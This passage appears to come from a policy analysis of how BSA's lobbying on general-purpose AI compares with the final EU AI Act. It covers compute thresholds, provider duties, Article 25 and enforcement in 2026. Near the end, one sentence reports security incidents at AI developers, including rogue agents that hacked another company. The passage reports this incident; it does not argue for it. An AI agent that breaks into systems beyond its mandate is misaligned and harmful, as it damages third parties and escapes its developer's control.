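On the day of the failed meeting, BSA and five other associations published the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). In September 2022 BSA had urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI outright. The joint statement still objects that such rules depart from the risk-based approach, but it also describes what any duties for foundation models should look like. By then both the Council and the Parliament had voted for rules of some kind, so the associations probably had more to gain from shaping them than from opposing them all.

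Their main complaint was that the criteria for "highly capable" or "high impact" models were not clearly linked to the risk of the AI systems that companies built with them. This was a fair criticism of the threshold of 10,000 business users, which the October plan applied to systems and the November draft applied to models. A model could exceed that threshold even if every customer used it for low-risk tasks such as filing receipts, although its provider could then argue for an exemption. The presidency had earlier considered using the number of high-risk applications built on a model, which would have addressed the complaint, but its November draft left this out.

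The case for a compute threshold rests on a different idea of risk. Bas noted that training compute correlates strongly with a model's performance and is easy to measure. A threshold would spare smaller developers, and a law covering only a handful of companies could impose stricter requirements on them. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* similarly argued that large developers can better afford compliance, while a small firm with few customers would do less damage.

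Some of the dangers Bas had in mind do not come from high-risk products. Rules based on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment or border control, would miss a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The associations' test does not address this problem well because it looks only at the systems companies build on a model.

But compute is a crude measure of danger, as Bas partly conceded. Some abilities do not grow with compute, and narrow models for drug discovery can be dangerous with far less of it. The cost of compute also halves roughly every 30 months, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover the smaller developers it was meant to exempt. The range of thresholds suggests that nobody knew where serious risk began. Bas suggested 10^24 operations, which only seven models then exceeded. The presidency's figure was 10^26, and the final Act set the threshold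 at 10^25.

That supports the associations' second point, that any technical measure should rest on scientific consensus and on consultation with industry, academics and civil society. The presidency admitted that its proxy came from very recent research on language models alone. But a consensus could have taken years to form, and the drafts allowed the Commission to update the threshold. Some thirty other industry organisations went further than BSA, claiming that the idea of a high-impact model "cannot be measured", according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023).

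On enforcement, the six associations asked for consistency with international talks and for co-regulation, in which companies and outside experts help work out the rules. This was milder than the self-regulation the three governments wanted. The codes of practice in the presidency's draft came close to co-regulation. The Commission could invite developers to help write the codes, civil society could support the process, and the Commission would decide whether to approve the result.

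The associations also wanted the Act to "formalize a mechanism" for foundation-model providers to share information with deployers about their models' capabilities and limitations. This was a request for more regulation, and BSA's 2021 paper had not included it. The mechanism would have helped the many BSA members that build on other companies' models.

The associations turned last to copyright. EU law already let companies mine text and data for training unless the rights holder had opted out, and the associations saw no need for further copyright rules in an act about health, safety and fundamental rights. They objected that these "late additions" had gone through no impact assessment or consultation. The Parliament had voted in June for a public summary of copyrighted training material, however, so the rules were not quite so late. Disclosure is also still necessary when rights holders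 can opt out, because a photographer who has done so cannot tell whether a developer respected that choice without knowing what the developer trained on. Even a detailed summary might not list individual photographs.

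## The final rules on general-purpose models compared with BSA's requests

On 8 December 2023, eleven days after BSA and its partners published their joint statement, the negotiators reached a political agreement that kept the tiered approach. Matteo Quattrocchi responded for BSA the next day, congratulating the EU institutions and saying the Act still needed "additional work to finalize the many technical aspects". He did not mention general-purpose AI, which had been BSA's main objection to the drafts, but BSA may have preferred to wait for the final wording.

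The final text put the rules on general-purpose models in their own chapter, Articles 51 to 56. The high-risk duties stayed in another chapter and still depended on how companies use AI.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers cannot easily check whether a model meets this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission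 bases its enforcement on them.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists four duties for providers of these models:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build the model into their own systems the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act
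- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

Under Article 54, developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. The list of obligations is much shorter than the Parliament's list from June 2023. The developer of an ordinary model does not have to reduce risks to democracy, run a quality management system or register the model.

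Open-source developers owe neither set of documentation and need no representative, provided they publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To qualify, they must also publish at least the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, so downstream companies still get some information. Under the guidelines' strict reading of "open-source", a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The copyright duties still apply to open-source developers, because a model's parameters reveal little about the data used to train it.

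### The threshold for systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models have further duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

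For many language models, a developer can estimate the figure with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training software corrects it. The first two models below are unnamed examples from the guidelines, and the last two are invented.

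| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Probably not general-purpose |
| Guidelines, model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Probably general-purpose |
| Invented, smaller | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, below the systemic-risk threshold |
| Invented, larger | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk |

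Developers estimate the computing power used in training themselves, and the guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. They must include the computing power used to generate private training data, even data they later discard. But if they train a small model on a larger one's output, they need not include the computing power used to train the larger model. A developer could therefore build a very capable model that stays below the threshold, and the Commission would have to classify it by a separate decision.

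A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can learn this before training starts, since companies reserve computing capacity in advance. Early notice is especially important for open-source models because measures to comply with the law may be harder to carry out once a model is public, according to a recital in the copy of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

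The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, for example by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the case. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the model poses none.

Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, sets out the added duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The article does not require the outside red-teaming and independent audits that were in the October 2023 plan.

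Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, as in the presidency's draft of November 2023. Article 56 now governs these codes. According to the guidelines, providers that use other means may receive more requests for information. The Commission originally had the power to make a code valid throughout the EU, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed that power.

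### Companies that adapt someone else's model

The Act does not specify when a company that adapts a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines propose that this happens when the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

For the larger invented model, the limit would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the company would exceed the limit only if it trained the model on more than a third as much text as its developer did, or over 5 trillion tokens. A vendor that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of customer-service records would use 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes it as exceptional for a company to become a provider by exceeding the limit.

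A company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on all the duties in Article 55. A company that neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it would use a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This gives a lower limit for the larger invented model, so a downstream company has a reason to ask its supplier for the original figure.

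*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies in the value chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Fine-tuners have the least secure position, because the one-third test exists only in guidelines that the Commission can withdraw and the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

### Who is responsible for a high-risk product

A company that builds a product on a model can have heavy duties without changing the model. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule on changed purposes explicitly covers general-purpose systems, as BSA requested in August 2021.

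The original company then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. If a university repurposed the document tool from the associations' 2022 example to rank applicants, the university would now have the high-risk duties and the developer would have to give it this help.

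However, the developer would have no obligations under this rule if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is more lenient to developers than the Council's exclusion clause of 2022, which required good faith and action against misuse. It also gives software vendors much of what BSA and its partners requested in September 2023, when they asked to be able to forbid high-risk uses. The AI Now Institute's objection to legal disclaimers therefore still applies to systems, but it applies less to models because Article 53 contains no such exception. A developer that bans high-risk uses of its model must still document the model for the companies that build on it.

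Article 25 also requires suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the maker needs. The AI Office may publish template terms for these contracts, but nobody has to use them, so a small firm that depends on a large supplier may have little influence over the terms of its contract.

### BSA's requests and the final text

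The table compares BSA's main requests with the Act. BSA made most of them jointly with other associations.

| Request | Who made it | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave general-purpose AI out, except in high-risk uses | BSA and other associations, 2022 and 2023 | Articles 53 and 55 apply to models whatever their use | Refused |
| No automatic high-risk duties for upstream providers | BSA, 2021 and 2022 | Article 25 places them on the company that makes a system high-risk | Met |
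| A formal mechanism for sharing information with deployers | BSA and five associations, 2023 | Article 53 requires documentation for companies that build systems, but not for all deployers | Partly met |
| Criteria for the most capable models linked to the risk of the systems built on them | BSA and five associations, 2023 | Article 51 relies mainly on the model's capabilities, presumed from compute | Refused |
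| Co-regulation | BSA and five associations, 2023 | Companies help develop codes of practice, backed by binding duties | Met |
| No new copyright duties | BSA and five associations, 2023 | Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Refused |

BSA got much of what it wanted on how companies should divide responsibility, but it did not keep the law from regulating models. The copyright result was also unfavorable to BSA because the public summary is a new burden, though the required copyright policy mostly concerns rules that already existed.

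The matches do not prove that BSA changed anyone's mind. Slovenia's presidency had proposed a rule like Article 25 in 2021, the Parliament had voted for information sharing five months before the joint statement, and three governments had demanded codes of practice. BSA was one of many organisations calling for such rules.

### Boué's description of the Act

In November 2024, Boué praised an approach that addresses risks along the value chain "rather than regulating the underlying models". BSA's published excerpt of his remark begins "This is the right approach" and omits whatever came before, so "this" could mean the whole Act or only its rules on high-risk uses.

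The remark is wrong as a description of the whole Act, which also regulates underlying models. A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, even if its customers use the model only to edit meeting minutes. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also test it and protect it from theft. These rules did not apply until August 2025, but they were in the Act when it was adopted.

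If Boué meant the high-risk rules, he was right, because those rules depend on use and Article 25 spreads responsibility along the value chain. The European Commission's website also describes the Act as risk-based rules "regarding specific uses of AI", so Boué's shorthand was not unusual.

Boué also said the Act was targeting the bias that a company can introduce by refining a licensed model, but the Act does this only in some cases. A company that uses the refined model to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must check its data. The high-risk rules do not apply if the company uses the model to recommend films, and it would almost certainly also fall below the one-third limit for model providers.

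### BSA on the code and the guidelines

By 2025 BSA was arguing about how to apply the law to models, no longer about whether the law should cover them. Hadrien Valembois, a policy director in Brussels, now spoke for BSA on the subject. In BSA's *AI Refill*, published that June, he objected to using training compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. He argued that high-performing models may need less compute, and that the rule could wrongly include small models trained for a long time. He compared the rule to "judging a car's danger by engine size alone" rather than by how people use the car.

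The Commission's examples support the technical point. Model C has less than a sixth of model A's parameters, yet only model C passes the 10^23 compute threshold. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions above and below the threshold. The comparison with cars supports BSA less well, because governments regulate how manufacturers build cars as well as how people drive them, and a car with faulty brakes is dangerous even with a careful driver.

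Valembois also wanted companies that modify a model to be responsible only for their own changes. The final guidelines largely follow this approach, except where someone makes a very large modification to a model with systemic risk.

BSA had joined ten industry groups in criticising a draft of the code of practice, which they thought went beyond the Act, especially on copyright. When the final version appeared on 10 July, BSA (2025) welcomed its better protection of trade secrets and said that some of its concerns had been "partially addressed". Three weeks later, BSA (2025) called parts of the chapters on copyright and systemic risk "complex and burdensome". It also complained that the guidelines had come out on 18 July, only 15 days before the duties took effect on 2 August. It said that many companies could not tell until then whether the duties applied to them.

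The complaint about timing was fair, although Valembois overstated it when he said there was "no grace period". The Commission could not impose fines for another year, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

### Models first, high-risk uses later

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay also covers Article 25, so the rule that most resembles BSA's request does not apply yet.

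The rules on models were not delayed. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For now, the EU is enforcing these rules, which BSA opposed, while the part of the Act it supported is on hold.

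Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which could help BSA members whose suppliers do not give them the documentation they are owed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

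They followed a series of security incidents at large AI developers, including one in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

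These incidents add to the case against regulating only high-risk uses. A list of sensitive uses would not cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers, so the Commission would have had little basis for its questions.

It is less clear how well the Commission can check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, two members of the European Parliament and several civil society groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures.
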